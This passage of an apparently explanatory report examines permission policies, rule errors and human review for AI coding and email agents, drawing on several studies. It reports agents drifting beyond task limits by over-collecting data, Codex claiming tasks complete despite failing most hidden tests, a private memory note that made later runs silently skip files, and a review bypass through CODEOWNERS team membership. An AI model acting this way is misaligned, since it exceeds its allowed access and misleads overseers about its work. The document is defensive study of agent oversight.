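The rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for everyday work, because Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Some boundaries come from professional norms that nobody had written down for the agent, so an agent that drifts isn't always disobeying an instruction. In a manual check of 20 tasks, only 70% could feasibly be completed within the boundary.

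Code could have stopped most of the drift the benchmark measured. The benchmark detects drift by comparing each tool call, including its arguments, with a list of violations for that task. A harness could make the same comparison before running each call and refuse any that match. But the list is hard to write. The email agent may well need the customer's history for its next task, so a permanent limit on its role would be too strict. Someone would have to write new permissions for every task, and the list would catch only the shortcuts its author had thought of. Writing the benchmark's lists took a language model, trial runs and up to three rounds of revision for each task.

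### Rules that are themselves wrong

Enforcement makes a rule more reliable, whether the rule is good or bad. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy. Three of the studies above contain examples of such mistakes.

The rules file in Dhuri's study required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Under another rule, any part of the server that might receive the same request twice had to require an idempotency key, which identifies the request so that a repeated payment request, for example, doesn't charge the customer again. Dhuri hadn't noticed that these rules could conflict. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI made the key mandatory in parts of the server where the task hadn't specified it, and those parts then rejected requests without one.

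Dhuri had prepared hidden tests for 12 of the repositories that Codex worked on, and none of the tests sent a key. Codex passed 99.0% of them without the rules file and 67.7% with it. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In 11 of 36 steps with the file, Codex reported the task complete even though it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests, which did send the key, had passed.

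The file was partly responsible for Codex's result, because it also contained an instruction to choose the strictest reading of an unclear requirement. Dhuri accepts that the agent's interpretation was defensible. The size of the drop is uncertain because there was only one run per repository, later steps built on earlier mistakes, and Codex used its default model instead of the one Dhuri had planned. Still, a check that enforced the rule on keys would probably have made all four agents fail the same tests. ContextCov might have generated such a check, since it interprets vague rules strictly.

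A policy can also become wrong without any change to its text. Lee and Lee prepared 90 changes to a data-sharing agreement and calculated how each affected 344,512 possible requests. Six changes altered only the classification of a field, for example by no longer marking it as sensitive. All six changed which requests the software would allow, but a program that looked for dangerous edits to the policy's text flagged none of them.

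The shop has a similar weakness. Its CODEOWNERS file requires approval from `@shop/test-owners` for changes to the tests. If somebody adds the reviewing agent's account to that team, the agent's approval counts as an owner's, even though the file hasn't changed.

Lee and Lee propose treating every change of classification as a policy change and sending it to a human. This would have caught all six, but they haven't yet built the register it requires. Such checks also need careful wording. Another set of conditions, meant to catch edits that give someone more rights, missed 33 of 69 edits when applied literally and none when read more broadly.

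In the third example, the specification that Dhruv and colleagues gave every agent didn't explain how to translate one small file in the physics program. That file defines four levels of numerical precision that more than 200 other files use. Some agents turned the four levels into C++ types and others into plain integers. Both versions passed every test because the tested code never used the definitions directly.

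CodeScribe's enforced limits made no difference here, since neither translation exceeded any limit. Only the first Claude Code run, which had its limits in the prompt, detected the gap, and it marked the file for human review. That run also saved a note in Claude Code's private memory. Later runs read the note and skipped the file's whole directory, and the project's own records did not explain why.

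### Better tasks and better review

One could argue that permissions are the wrong tool when an agent does something unnecessary with rights it needs, and that the developer should instead describe the task more clearly and have someone review the result. There is good evidence that clearer descriptions help. The sentence about scope reduced unrequested actions to 0.0%. Geng and Neubig attribute the difference between the CAID runs that scored 8.7% and 34.3% to the manager's assignments. In the weaker run, the manager never assigned anyone the file that much of the library depended on.

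Writing a clearer task is harder than it sounds, though. Dhuri thought that "exactly what each task asks" was clear, and three of four agents agreed. The physicists and software engineers who wrote the translation specification knew the program well and still left out the precision levels. People tend to notice such gaps only when an agent runs into them, so the shop should tell its agents to stop and report an unclear instruction instead of choosing an interpretation.

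Review also seemed to help in a small experiment on eight Commit0 libraries. Engineers who checked their own work passed 55.1% of the tests. When the manager also reviewed every round, the pass rate rose to 60.2%, but the work took 64% longer. Both figures come from an early stage of CAID's development, and a five-point difference on eight libraries could be due to chance.

Human reviewers are scarcer than agents. Lee and Lee estimate that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participants in a dataspace, but they didn't test whether those approvers would notice a bad change. Anthropic's trial gives some reason to doubt it, since paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, although reviewing one finished change is easier than answering a stream of prompts.

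Review also depends on what is visible in an agent's output. If the backend agent rewrites the discount rules, the reviewer can see the change and reject it before the merge. But in most of the drift that Cao and colleagues measured, the agent collected too much data, usually early in the run. A reviewer may find nothing wrong with the finished email, and rejecting it wouldn't undo the search of the manager's mailbox.

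The reply is therefore much stronger for edits than for reading data or sending it out. For an edit inside `api/`, the shop can accept a broad permission and rely on a clear task and careful review. It should give an agent access to customer records or passwords only for a task that needs them, even if someone has to grant that access again for the next task.
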